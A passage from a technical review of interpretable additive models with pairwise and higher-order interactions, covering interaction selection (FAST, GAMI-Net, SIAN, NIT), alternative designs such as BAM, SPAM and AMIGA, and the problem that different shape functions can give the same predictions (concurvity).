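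FAST is quick because it first sorts each covariate into a few bins, eight in the experiments of Lou and colleagues, and stores running totals. After computing the total for one quadrant, it gets the other three by subtraction, without going through the data again. On 10,000 simulated cases with ten covariates, ranking all the pairs took less than a second after the single functions had been fitted, while the most accurate rival method took almost a week. FAST ranked ten of the eleven true pairs at the top and one false pair above the eleventh, which was very weak.

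FAST is less reliable when there are many pairs and too few cases. In simulations with 100 covariates (4,950 pairs), it needed about a million cases before its average precision passed 0.7. Average precision is 1 when every true pair ranks above every false one. Correlated covariates also cause errors, because FAST scores each pair separately. If $x_6$ closely follows $x_1$, a real interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ makes $x_2$ and $x_6$ seem to interact as well. Lou and colleagues found that this matters less once the model contains both pairs, because the false pair's contribution shrinks quickly during fitting.

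Most people who use GA2Ms today use a version called the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced in a free software package. The EBM boosts one covariate at a time in rotation, in steps so small that the order of the covariates doesn't matter, and averages models fitted to different samples of the data. It then detects interacting pairs of covariates automatically.

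### Whether a few pairs are enough

Lou and colleagues tested GA2Ms on ten datasets and found them almost as accurate as random forests, which average many unrestricted decision trees. The GA2Ms included every possible pair on the smaller datasets and 1,000 pairs on the larger ones, so the comparison supports adding pairwise interactions but doesn't show that a few are enough. On one telecommunications dataset with about 1,100 possible pairs, choosing 1,000 at random worked nearly as well as choosing them with FAST. The choice mattered more on a dataset with 5,000 covariates, where 1,000 random pairs reduced error from 3.95% to 3.53% and 1,000 pairs chosen with FAST reduced it to 2.91%.

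The pneumonia model is better evidence, because Caruana and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the number of pairs, which came to ten out of 1,035. Those ten barely raised the AUC, though, so few pairs were enough partly because there was little to gain from interactions. In the readmission model, 500 pairs raised the AUC from 0.780 to 0.783. The bike rental data are a harder test, since interactions there account for about half of a first-order model's error.

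### Heredity and other limits on pairs

An EBM keeps every single function, and the user has to set the number of pairs or tune it. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, objected that the result can be extremely complex when there are many covariates. Their model, GAMI-Net, has a small neural network for each curve and each pair, and removes the ones it doesn't need in three stages:

1. Train all the single functions and rank them by how much their contributions vary across cases. Add them back one at a time in that order, and keep the shortest list whose error on held-out data is within 1% of the best.
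2. Rank the candidate pairs on the residuals with a version of FAST, train at most 20 of them, and shorten the list in the same way.
3. Retrain all the remaining functions together.

In the second stage, a pair is a candidate only if at least one of its two covariates kept its single function. This rule is called weak heredity, whereas strong heredity requires both covariates to have kept theirs. Yang and colleagues justify the rule mainly by noting that it shortens the search and that statisticians who reviewed many published experiments found that interactions mostly involve factors that also have effects of their own.

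The heredity rule can fail for an exclusive-or pattern, such as the two drugs that work only separately. When both curves are flat, the first stage removes them, and the rule then excludes the only function that would predict recovery. In the simulated wave of Xiong and colleagues, only $x_1$ has an effect of its own, so weak heredity allows the pair but strong heredity excludes it. Yang and colleagues found that dropping the rule made no significant difference to accuracy, but their simulated data would not have revealed the problem because every covariate that mattered also had an effect of its own.

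GAMI-Net also penalizes overlap between a pair function and the curves of its two covariates. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) notes that this penalty is a soft constraint, so some overlap can remain, whereas heredity is a hard constraint.

Other methods choose the pairs while training the rest of the model. NODE-GA2M, by Chang and colleagues, consists of layers of small decision trees. Each tree starts with weighted mixtures of all the covariates as its inputs, and training narrows these to at most two covariates. A tree can pass its output to another tree only if both use the same two covariates, because any other connection would create an interaction among more than two covariates.

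Ibrahim, Afriat and colleagues (2023), in *GRAND-SLAMIN' Interpretable Additive Modeling with Structural Constraints*, give each component a switch. Let $z_j$ be 1 if the model includes the single function of covariate $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $z_{jk}$ be a similar switch for a pair. The model multiplies the pair function $f_{jk}$ by

$$z_{jk} \quad \text{(no heredity)}, \qquad (z_j + z_k - z_j z_k)\, z_{jk} \quad \text{(weak)}, \qquad z_j z_k z_{jk} \quad \text{(strong)}.$$

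The middle expression is zero when both single functions are off, and the last is zero when either is off. A penalty on the number of open switches keeps the model small. During training the switches can take values between 0 and 1 so the program can adjust them gradually, and another penalty pushes them to 0 or 1.

Ibrahim and colleagues report how many covariates their models use, but not how many pairs. On data about company bankruptcies, the model without heredity used all 95 covariates. With strong heredity it typically used seven, although the number varied a lot between runs. Seven covariates allow at most 21 pairs. The AUC was 0.905 with strong heredity, compared with 0.925 with weak heredity and 0.939 for an EBM. On several other datasets, strong heredity removed few covariates or none. On the bike rentals, the single curves varied less from run to run with strong heredity than without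 any.

The simplest limit is a number that the user sets in advance. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* limits both curves and pairs this way. The versions that include every pair ran out of memory above about 100 covariates, while the restricted ones handled 5,000. On one dataset with 4,296 covariates, a model with 50 curves classified 75.5% of cases correctly. Adding 50 pairs clearly helped, raising this to 79.1%, compared with 77.1% for a NAM with all 4,296 curves. On another dataset, with 2,000 covariates, a model with 50 curves and 50 pairs reached 87.7%, below the full NAM's 89.5%.

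| Model | Data | Covariates | Possible pairs | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA2M with FAST | Pneumonia | 46 | 1,035 | 10 |
| GA2M with FAST | Readmission | 3,956 | 7.8 million | 500 |
| GAMI-Net | Simulated, two true pairs | 100 | 4,950 | 2 |
| GAMI-Net | Bank marketing | 16 | 120 | 8 |
| GAMI-Net | Bike rentals | 12 | 66 | 20 |
| NODE-GA2M | Bike rentals | 11 | 55 | probably 55 |
| NODE-GA2M | Intensive care | 17 | 136 | probably 136 |
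| Neural additive model with feature selection | Six datasets | 561 to 5,000 | 157,000 to 12.5 million | 50 or 500, set in advance |

Chang and colleagues write that NODE-GA2M learned 67 interactions on the bike rentals and 154 on the intensive-care data, but the 11 covariates in the first dataset form only 55 pairs and the 17 in the second form only 136. The reported numbers match the total count of the constant, all the single functions and all the pairs: 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 and 1 + 17 + 136 = 154. The model therefore seems to have kept every pair. Choosing pairs during training doesn't guarantee a short list unless something also limits its length.

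GAMI-Net's count for the bike rentals is also uncertain, because it kept 20, the most allowed, and might have kept more with a higher limit.

### Irregular heat maps

Even a short list of pairs is hard to read if each heat map is complicated. Yang and colleagues complain that EBMs show sudden jumps that nobody can explain. In their data on bank customers, the EBM's curve for age fluctuated strongly between 80 and 90. Neural networks give smoother curves and surfaces, though a smooth surface can still have many bumps. Even a clear plot may make no sense to an expert. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which describes EBMs with pairs chosen by FAST, warns that domain knowledge does not necessarily justify a transparent model's explanations.

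Koike (2026), in *BAM*, takes the objection further and argues that people cannot meaningfully interpret the pair functions of current GA2Ms or check them against what they know. The standard EBM software allows five pairs per covariate by default, so a model with 30 covariates can have 150 heat maps. To plot an EBM of survival on the Titanic, Koike had to reduce the number to one pair for every two covariates, and still found the overall picture difficult to grasp.

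Koike's alternative, the bivariate additive model or BAM, allows only one shape for each pair function, a single hill or valley with roughly elliptical contours. The function is

$$f(u, v) = a \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{h_1^2}{\lambda_1} + \frac{h_2^2}{\lambda_2}\right]\right),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two covariates and $a$ is the height, which is negative for a valley. The distances $h_1$ and $h_2$ run from the center along two perpendicular axes, which can be at any angle to the axes of the plot. Each $\lambda$ sets how far the hill extends along its axis and can differ between the two sides of the center, so one slope can be steep and the opposite one gentle.

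Eight numbers describe the whole function: one height, two coordinates for the center, one angle and four widths. A heat map with 20 values per covariate needs 400 numbers. The model is the sum of a constant and a fixed number of these components, with no separate curves. Training chooses the covariates for each component much as it does in NODE-GA2M. If it chooses the same covariate for both inputs, the component becomes a function of that covariate alone. Because the result depends heavily on the starting point, Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the one with the lowest training error.

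A BAM could represent the age and cancer example with a constant of −1.6, a narrow hill of height 1.0 for 40-year-olds with cancer and a narrow valley of depth 1.0 for 40-year-olds without it. This is arguably easier to read than two curves and a correction, because each component describes a recognizable group of patients. Koike's own example is a model of survival on the Titanic with three components. One raises the chance of survival for women in first class, one lowers it for adults in the lower class, and one raises it for women traveling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger they contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. With a constant of −0.010, the score is −1.92, which means a 13% chance of survival, and the passenger died.

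Koike compared BAMs of 15 components with EBMs on six datasets. Lower is better for RMSE, and higher is better for AUC.

| Data | EBM, single functions only | BAM | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (RMSE) | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bike rentals (RMSE) | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| Wine quality (RMSE) | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Titanic survival (AUC) | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
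| Income (AUC) | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

BAM's best result is on the bike rentals, and it is also good evidence for the second claim of Lou and colleagues. With fifteen simple components, BAM achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that the EBM got from adding pairs. Elsewhere BAM loses more accuracy than Koike's description of it as comparable to standard GAMs suggests. On four of the six datasets, BAM was less accurate than an EBM with single functions only, which is also easier to read. Compared with the EBM with pairs, BAM's error was 27% higher on house prices and 34% higher on bike rentals. The differences on the Titanic data are too small to mean much, because results there varied by about 0.04 between test sets.

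Koike shows how readable a BAM is with a Titanic model that has three components, but the accuracy figures come from models with 15. Accuracy generally rose with the number of components, so a user who wants a model as short as the Titanic example has to give up more accuracy than the table shows. Several components can also involve the same covariate. To find out what age does in a BAM, a reader has to add up every component that includes age, and there may be no curve for age alone to start from.

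## The case for a few higher-order interactions in additive neural networks

The main reason for stopping at pairs is that a heat map has only two axes. Data can also contain joint effects of three or more covariates, and some researchers adjust the maximum order to what a model needs, accepting these larger components as long as there are only a few. Enouen and Liu, who developed the most complete version of this approach, call the maximum order the "interpretability index".

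### Weighting and penalizing orders

Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011), in *Additive Gaussian Processes*, gave each order its own weight and let the data set the weights. A Gaussian process predicts the outcome of a new case from the outcomes of similar cases, and a function called a kernel measures the similarity. Suppose there are three covariates, and let $z_j$ be the similarity of two patients in covariate $j$ alone, from 0 for very different values to 1 for equal ones. The kernel is

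$$k = \sigma_1^2 (z_1 + z_2 + z_3) + \sigma_2^2 (z_1 z_2 + z_1 z_3 + z_2 z_3) + \sigma_3^2\, z_1 z_2 z_3.$$

For two patients of the same age who differ in everything else, only the first part is well above zero. If $\sigma_1^2$ dominates, the model learns the effect of age from all patients of similar age, as a first-order GAM does. If $\sigma_3^2$ dominates, it learns only from patients who resemble each other in all three covariates. With $d$ covariates the kernel has $2^d - 1$ products, but a recursive formula computes their sum in about $d^2$ steps.

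The fitted weights estimate how much of the variation comes from each order, and they differ greatly between datasets:

| Data | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Higher orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 70.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Servo motor | 58.7% | 27.4% | 0.0% | 13.9% |
| Heart disease | 77.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.5% |
| Housing prices | 0.1% | 0.6% | 80.6% | 18.8% |
| Liver disorders | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0.1% |
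| Diabetes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.6% |

When low-order functions dominate, a reader can see most of the model by plotting them. Duvenaud and colleagues plotted them for the concrete dataset, where allowing interactions also cut the squared error from 0.149 to 0.089.

But a large weight on a high order doesn't prove that the model needs it. On the diabetes data, almost all the weight went to orders above three, yet a first-order Gaussian process misclassified 22.4% of cases and the full model 23.1%. On the liver data, the two figures were 29.8% and 30.1%. Each weight also covers a whole order. The eight covariates in the concrete data form 56 triples, and a reader can't tell from the 13.8% which of them to look at.

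Tsang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*, brought the idea to neural networks. They first showed why interactions are hard to see in an ordinary network by training networks on data from $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, a function with two separate interacting pairs. With common penalties on the weights, the first hidden layer kept the pairs apart. In the second layer, nearly every unit that used either pair mixed all four covariates, so a reader could not recover the pairs from that layer.

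In NIT, the network above the first layer consists of 20 separate blocks. Each block has a gate for every covariate, which training pushes toward 0 (closed) or 1 (open). The order $k_b$ of block $b$ is the sum of its gates. Training adds this penalty to the prediction error:

$$\max\Big(\max_b k_b - K,\ 0\Big) + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } k_b \text{ over the blocks in use}.$$

The first part is positive only if some block uses more than $K$ covariates. The second part favors small or empty blocks. After training, each block is a component function, so the model has at most 20.

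Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, suggest a similar penalty, proportional to the order of each interaction, for a hypothetical decision tree with more flexible splits. This is lenient from a reader's point of view, because a triple is penalised only one and a half times as much as a pair, while its table has 20 times as many numbers when each covariate takes 20 values.

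The best argument for NIT comes from models with a small $K$, the maximum number of covariates that can interact. Tsang and colleagues predicted whether intensive-care patients would be readmitted within 30 days. With $K = 2$, one fitted model reduced 40 covariates to six curves and four heat maps. Models with this setting had an average AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.77 for an unrestricted network. Raising $K$ to 6 increased the AUC by only about 0.01. Higher orders helped more on bike rentals, where the error fell from 0.31 at $K = 2$ to 0.26 at $K = 3$ and 0.24 at $K = 4$, compared with 0.22 for the unrestricted network.

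Tsang and colleagues also trained NIT to tell cats from deer in photographs, and it matched an unrestricted network once $K$ reached 20. But a component that takes 20 pixels has no readable plot, so the model gains little transparency from being additive. They also warn that training may settle on the wrong interactions.

### How SIAN selects its components

The sparse interaction additive network (SIAN) of Enouen and Liu separates the search for interactions from the fitting of the final model. The procedure has four steps:

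1. Train an ordinary neural network on all the covariates.
2. Score each covariate by how much the network's output changes with it, and keep those that score above a threshold.
3. Form candidate pairs from the covariates that passed, score them in the same way and keep the strong ones. Continue with triples and larger groups up to the maximum order $K$.
4. Train a new additive model with one small subnetwork for each group that passed.

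The ordinary network serves only as a guide, and the final model does not contain it.

The scores come from an adapted version of Archipelago, a method for detecting interactions in any model. It compares a patient's observed values with a set of baseline values, such as zeros. For a pair, the score is

$$\omega_{12} = \left(\frac{f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)}{h_1 h_2}\right)^2.$$

Here $f(1,0)$ is the network's output with the first covariate at its observed value and the second at its baseline, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the distances between the observed and baseline values. In the earlier example, two drugs each raise a risk score by 1 and together raise it by 5, so with $h_1 = h_2 = 1$ the numerator is $5 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 3$ and the interaction score is 9. If the drugs together raised the risk score by 2, the numerator would be zero. A triple needs eight outputs instead of four, combined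 in the same alternating way. The program computes each interaction score once with the remaining covariates at their observed values and once at their baselines, then averages over many patients.

Heredity shortens the search by making a group a candidate only if more than half of its subgroups with one covariate fewer have passed. A pair needs both of its single covariates to have passed, a triple needs at least two of its three pairs, and a group of five needs at least three of its five groups of four. If 10 of 30 covariates pass the first round, the program scores 45 pairs instead of 435.

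SIAN's heredity rule allows exclusive-or patterns, which GAMI-Net's excludes. If two drugs cure patients separately but not together, taking the first drug changes the outcome by +1 or −1, depending on whether the patient also takes the second. These changes average to zero, so the drug's curve is flat, but SIAN squares them before averaging. Both drugs therefore pass the first round if the ordinary network has learned the pattern.

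Enouen and Liu proved that, with yes-or-no covariates and exact outputs, the procedure finds every true interaction along with all of its subgroups. The subgroups give the reader more functions to follow. A single three-way interaction comes with three pairwise functions and three single-covariate functions, for seven components in all, even if some have no effect of their own.

They also give a statistical argument for keeping only a few large groups. With 20 values per covariate, the 32,254 hospital records in one of their datasets average 80 patients per cell in the table for a pair, but only four per cell in the table for a triple. Leaving out a component improves the predictions when the error in estimating it is larger than the component itself. *Higher-Order Causal Structure Learning with Additive Models* (2025) later used SIANs in a method for working out which variables cause which.

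### SIAN's results at each order

Enouen and Liu tested SIAN on seven datasets. The hospital records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients, and the task is to predict which patients die. Higher is better in the two rows marked AUC, and lower is better in the others, which give squared errors.

| Data | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 5 | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
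| MIMIC-III deaths (AUC) | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Higgs boson (AUC) | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.823 |
| Appliance energy use | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
| Bike rentals | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
| California house prices | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| Wine quality | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| Song release year | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 |

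On the hospital records, even the first-order SIAN was slightly more accurate than the unrestricted network. Pairs added 0.007 to the AUC, triples added 0.001, and larger groups added nothing, so a user who tried each order would stop at pairs. On appliance energy use, one function per covariate gave the lowest error. On bike rentals, pairs provided nearly all of the improvement.

The case for triples is stronger on the house price dataset. Pairs reduced the error by 0.076, triples by another 0.024 and larger groups by 0.006. Song release year is the only dataset on which groups of three or more reduced the error more than pairs did, by 0.021 compared with 0.018.

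SIAN fell short of the unrestricted network on songs and on the Higgs boson data. Enouen and Liu infer that these datasets contain important interactions among more than five covariates, but in their own results NODE-GA2M, the tree-based model of Chang and colleagues, beat SIAN at order 5 on both datasets using only pairs. NODE-GA2M had an error of 0.806 on songs and an AUC of 0.811 on the Higgs data. At least part of SIAN's shortfall must therefore come from something other than its maximum order, perhaps its very small subnetworks or the pairs it left out.

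The strongest evidence for triples comes from a second experiment, in which Enouen and Liu used their selection procedure to add triples to NODE-GA2M. The error fell from 0.222 to 0.175 (21%) on house prices and from 0.521 to 0.496 on wine quality. Both versions consist of the same kind of trees, so comparing them isolates the effect of triples better than a comparison with an ordinary network does.

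The argument also depends on how many components the models keep. For the hospital records, the SIAN of order 2 keeps 45 of 465 possible components, apparently 17 curves and 28 heat maps. Enouen and Liu print all of them on a few pages and concede that a reader may need some time to digest each one. On bike rentals, a heat map of hour and working day and a curve for temperature together explain 84% of the variance. Enouen and Liu don't report the number of components for the models of order 3 and 5, which test whether a few higher-order interactions are enough.

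*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) updates this approach by using TabPFN, a large network trained on many synthetic tables so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training. The method, TabDistill, looks for groups of up to three covariates that interact in TabPFN's prediction for each case. It counts how often each group appears and adds the most frequent ones to an explainable boosting machine. The number of groups to add, between one and eight, is set in advance.

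On regression datasets, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5 among nine ways of choosing interactions, compared with 4.6 for FAST. Its advantage was greatest when the model was limited to a few interactions. But FAST finds only pairs, so TabDistill may have ranked higher because it allows triples or because it chooses better pairs, and the ranks do not show which. The datasets were small, with fewer than ten covariates and 2,000 cases each.

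*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) is mainly about how interactions make it harder to prove an explanation correct, but it also reports accuracy by interaction order. In sparse models of bike rentals, accuracy was 91.6% at order 2, 91.8% at order 3 and 93.0% at order 4. A sparsity setting changed along with the order, so the higher order may not account for the whole gain.

### Reading three-way components by slices

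Order matters more for neural components than for components with a simple formula. Anyone can read a rule that adds 0.5 to the score of patients who are over 80, have cancer and have low blood pressure, even though it involves three covariates. A subnetwork can't be written out this way, so readers need a plot. A curve or a heat map can show everything that a subnetwork with one or two inputs does, but no single plot can do this for a subnetwork with three.

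The size of the subnetwork does not reflect this. SIAN's subnetworks have hidden layers of 16, 12 and 8 units, so they have about 350 parameters with one input and 380 with three, while a table of their outputs grows from 20 numbers to 8,000.

Readers therefore fix one covariate at a few values and draw a heat map of the other two for each value. Enouen and Liu do this for the joint effect of latitude, longitude and population (the number of people in a census block) on California house prices. They plot the effect of location at a low and a high population for three parts of the state. In the maps, a high population goes with higher prices on the rural northern coast, but Los Angeles and San Francisco follow a different pattern. Enouen and Liu explain that the census divides large cities into smaller blocks, so a high count there doesn't mean a densely populated area.

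The slices made this pattern visible, but they have to be read carefully. The panels have different color scales, so the same color can represent different amounts across them. The three-way component is also only part of population's effect, because population has its own curve and may appear in pair functions.

With 20 levels of population, two slices also leave 18 heat maps unseen. This matters little if the function changes gradually between slices, as SIAN's functions tend to. Enouen and Liu consider this smoothness a possible weakness, because prices in a city can differ sharply from one block to the next, so they tried the tree-based version, which can represent sudden jumps. It was much more accurate on these data, but a reader can easily miss a jump that falls between two slices.

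Slicing works best when one of the covariates has few values. Two heat maps completely show a component of age, blood pressure and a yes-or-no covariate such as cancer. If all the covariates are continuous, a component of four covariates needs 400 heat maps at 20 values per covariate, and a component of five needs 8,000. A reader can examine at most a small sample of these.

### Multiplying curves

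An alternative to slicing is to give interactions a fixed form that a reader can work out from simpler parts. Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, use products of covariates:

$$P(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, x_i x_j + \sum_{i,j,l} w_{ijl}\, x_i x_j x_l + \cdots$$

The user sets the highest degree, which limits the order. In this model, called SPAM (scalable polynomial additive model), one number $w_{ijl}$ describes a whole three-way product. To avoid storing a weight for every group, SPAM builds the weights from a small number $R$ of vectors:

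$$w_{ijl} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r\, u_{ri}\, u_{rj}\, u_{rl}.$$

With 100 covariates there are a million such weights, but 50 vectors need only 5,050 numbers, from which a reader can still compute the exact weight of any group.

Each interaction in SPAM is simple, but there can still be many of them. A degree-three model with 100 covariates has 161,700 triples of different covariates. A plain product also can't represent an effect that rises and then falls, so Dubey and colleagues offer a neural version that replaces each covariate with a curve. The interaction of a pair becomes $w_{ij} f_i(x_i) f_j(x_j)$, and the reader looks up a value on each curve and multiplies the two values by the weight. However, they write that additive models stop being interpretable beyond pairs, and they found that pairs were enough to match ordinary networks on most of their tabular datasets.

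Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions*, multiply curves in a model of graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. Their model, AMIGA, describes each atom by its own covariates $x_1, \dots, x_d$ and by how often it takes part in each of $M$ motifs. A motif is a small pattern of connections, such as a triangle, that occurs more often in the training graphs than in randomly rewired ones. If $c_m$ measures an atom's participation in motif $m$, the atom contributes

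$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} f_k(x_k) + \sum_{m=1}^{M} s_m(c_m) + \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{d} a_k(x_k)\Big)\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{M} b_m(c_m)\Big).$$

The score of the molecule is a constant plus the contributions of all its atoms. Multiplying out the last term gives $dM$ products, one for each combination of a covariate and a motif. With ten covariates and eight motifs, the model has 36 curves: 18 that produce the 80 interactions and 18 for the separate effects. A model that fitted each interaction freely would need 80 heat maps in addition to the 18 curves for the separate effects. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues chose this design because people can keep track of only a few items at once.

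A reader can still follow a prediction exactly. For one molecule in a dataset on mutation-causing chemicals, the covariates contribute −0.70, the motifs 0.12 and the interactions −2.25. Adding the constant of 0.67 gives the score, −2.16. Most of the interaction total comes from three bromine atoms, each of which contributes −0.64 through the same motif.

The model needs fewer curves because it is strongly restricted. If the curve $a$ is −2 for bromine and 1 for fluorine, bromine's interaction with every motif is −2 times fluorine's. Fitting a separate function for each combination would allow the two elements to behave alike in triangles and differently in chains. The model also has no interactions between two covariates of an atom or between two motifs.

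Readers also need to interpret the interaction curves more carefully than ordinary shape functions. Doubling every $a$ curve and halving every $b$ curve changes no prediction, so a reader can't interpret the height of one curve without the other. Centering makes the three totals unique, but, as Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues point out, different sets of curves can still divide the interaction total differently among the products.

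AMIGA was more accurate than an earlier additive model for graphs on eight of ten datasets. It did worse than ordinary graph networks on most of the real datasets, with an AUC of 0.83 compared with 0.87 on the mutation data. It also recovered the correct curves from simulated graphs, but the simulated interaction was a product of two curves, the form AMIGA is restricted to, so the test doesn't measure how well it works when that restriction is wrong.

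### Several curves for each covariate

Neural additive experts, the method of Xiong and colleagues, keep one contribution per covariate but let the other covariates influence it. Each covariate has several curves, usually four, and its contribution is a weighted average of them:

$$o_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{jk}(x)\, g_{jk}(x_j), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{jk}(x) = 1.$$

The weights $r_{jk}$ come from a gate, a part of the network that takes all the covariates as input. Suppose age has two curves, with values 0.9 and 0.1 at age 70. For a 70-year-old patient whose weights are 0.75 and 0.25, age contributes 0.7. For another 70-year-old with the weights reversed, it contributes 0.3.

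During training, a penalty $\lambda$ on the differences between a covariate's curves controls how far the model departs from additivity. With a large penalty the curves merge, the weights no longer matter, and the model becomes an ordinary first-order GAM. Xiong and colleagues measure the result with

$$\text{additivity} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[o_j \mid x_j]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(o_j)}.$$

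This is the share of the variation in each contribution that the covariate itself explains, averaged over the covariates. It equals 1 if patients of the same age always get the same contribution for age, and likewise for every other covariate. On California house prices, the penalty had the following effect:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Additivity | Error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.451 |
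| 1 | 0.64 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.582 |

For comparison, a neural additive model had an error of 0.572, NODE-GA2M 0.476 and unrestricted boosted trees 0.443. The penalty can therefore rise to 1 with almost no loss of accuracy. Raising additivity to 0.90 loses about half of the improvement over the fully additive version.

The reader gets one plot per covariate, with a band between the lowest and highest curve. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so every contribution lies inside the band, even for cases unlike any in the training data. A narrow band means that the covariate has much the same effect for everyone. In a GA2M, the same information would be spread over all the heat maps that include the covariate.

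These plots only partly explain the model, though Xiong and colleagues count them as a full explanation. They limit each contribution to a band, but to find out where in the band a patient falls, the reader needs the gate, which combines all the covariates. Each contribution can therefore depend on every covariate, and in that sense the model has the highest order possible. Weld and Bansal's test requires that a reader be able to predict the effect of changing a covariate. The age plot alone doesn't allow this, because changing a patient's age can also shift the weights for blood pressure and every other covariate.

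The plot for longitude in the house-price model illustrates the difficulty. Between −120 and −119 degrees the band is wide and most houses lie near its lower edge, but the plot does not show which houses get the higher contributions. To find out, Xiong and colleagues removed the influence of the other covariates from the gate and drew a heat map of longitude and latitude, which showed that the houses near the coast were more expensive.

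## The case for doubt: different functions, same predictions

Zhang and colleagues question an assumption behind all the positions so far, that a plot is worth reading if a person can read it. Data constrain only the sum of the component functions, and very different components can have the same or nearly the same sum, which statisticians call nonidentifiability. Zhang and colleagues object in particular to papers that present fitted shape functions as facts about the real world.

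How serious the objection is depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone approving a model for hospital use wants to know what the model computes. A medical researcher may only want to learn whether age really raises the risk of readmission. Some kinds of nonidentifiability are a problem for one of these readers but hardly matter to the other.

### Shifted constants

In the simplest case, adding a number to one curve and subtracting it from another, or from the constant, changes no prediction. Centering the curves removes this freedom. If every combination of covariate values can occur, a first-order model has no other freedom. When only age changes, the age curve has to change by exactly as much as the score does, so its shape is fixed and only its height can vary. Shifted constants therefore complicate software but are not much of a problem for either reader.

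### Concurvity

When covariates depend on each other, the functions can differ much more without changing the predictions. Suppose every patient in a dataset entered the hospital in 2026, so age and year of birth add up to about 2026. One model adds 0.05 to the risk score for each year of age and doesn't use year of birth. Another adds 0.05 for each year the patient was born before 2026 and doesn't use age. The two models give nearly the same score to every patient in the data, but in 2036 their scores will differ. For a 60-year-old born in 1976, the first will add 3.0 and the second 2.5.

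Each model's plots describe it correctly, and someone checking either model could use them to work out what it will predict for 2036. But the medical researcher cannot tell from these data whether risk depends on age or on generation.

Concurvity extends this problem to curved relationships. Buja and colleagues introduced the term, and Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define the perfect case as one in which some constant $c_0$ and functions $g_j$, not all zero, satisfy

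$$c_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} g_j(x_j) = 0$$

for every case in the data. Adding any multiple of this sum to a fitted model changes the curves but not the predictions. In one of their simulations, $x_1$ follows a normal distribution, $x_2$ is its absolute value, and the outcome equals $x_2$. The two covariates are uncorrelated, so a check for ordinary correlation would find nothing wrong. Yet $t\,|x_1| + (1-t)\,x_2$ fits perfectly for every $t$, and the curve for $x_1$ can be a deep V, flat or anything in between.

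Real covariates rarely determine each other exactly, but an approximate relationship is enough. Zhang and colleagues simulated seven covariates, several of them built from the others. The outcome was

$$y = 2x_1^2 + x_5^3 + 2\sin(x_6) + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{where } x_5 = x_3^2 + \text{a little noise}.$$

Only $x_1$, $x_5$ and $x_6$ appear in the formula for $y$. But $x_5^3$ is almost the same as $x_3^6$, so a curve for $x_3$ can do the work of the curve for $x_5$. They fitted NAMs to different sets of covariates, five times each:

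| Covariates in the model | Test error (RMSE) | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_5, x_6$ | 0.528 | 0.012 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_6$ | 0.539 | 0.009 |
| All seven | 0.521 | 0.010 |

The noise in $y$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, so no model could do much better than these. The first two differ by about as much as separate runs of the same model do. Someone who saw only the second model would conclude that $x_3$ affects the outcome directly and that $x_5$ is irrelevant.

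Siems and colleagues found similar behavior in real data when they trained NAMs on California house prices from 60 random starting points. The curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other covariates, hardly changed between runs. The curves for population and number of households largely canceled each other out, so each made its covariate look more influential than it was. The importance of correlated covariates, such as longitude and latitude, also varied a lot between runs.

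This canceling can mislead even a reader who only wants to understand the model. The households curve gives the exact effect of changing the number of households while the population stays the same. But districts with more households nearly always have more people too, so the reader has to combine the two curves to see what the model predicts for such a district.

Some evidence indicates that curves can be more stable than this suggests. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) compared additive models fitted in four quite different ways: a network with a separate part for each covariate, backfitting, a single shared network, and averaged sets of one-split trees. After centering, the curves largely agreed, with the steps of the tree model following the smooth curves of the networks. This makes it less likely that the curves are accidents of one fitting method. It does not rule out other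 curves that fit, because each method returns only one solution and all four may favor similar ones. Di Cecco also accepts that correlated covariates can in principle allow different curves with similar accuracy.

### Penalizing correlated curves

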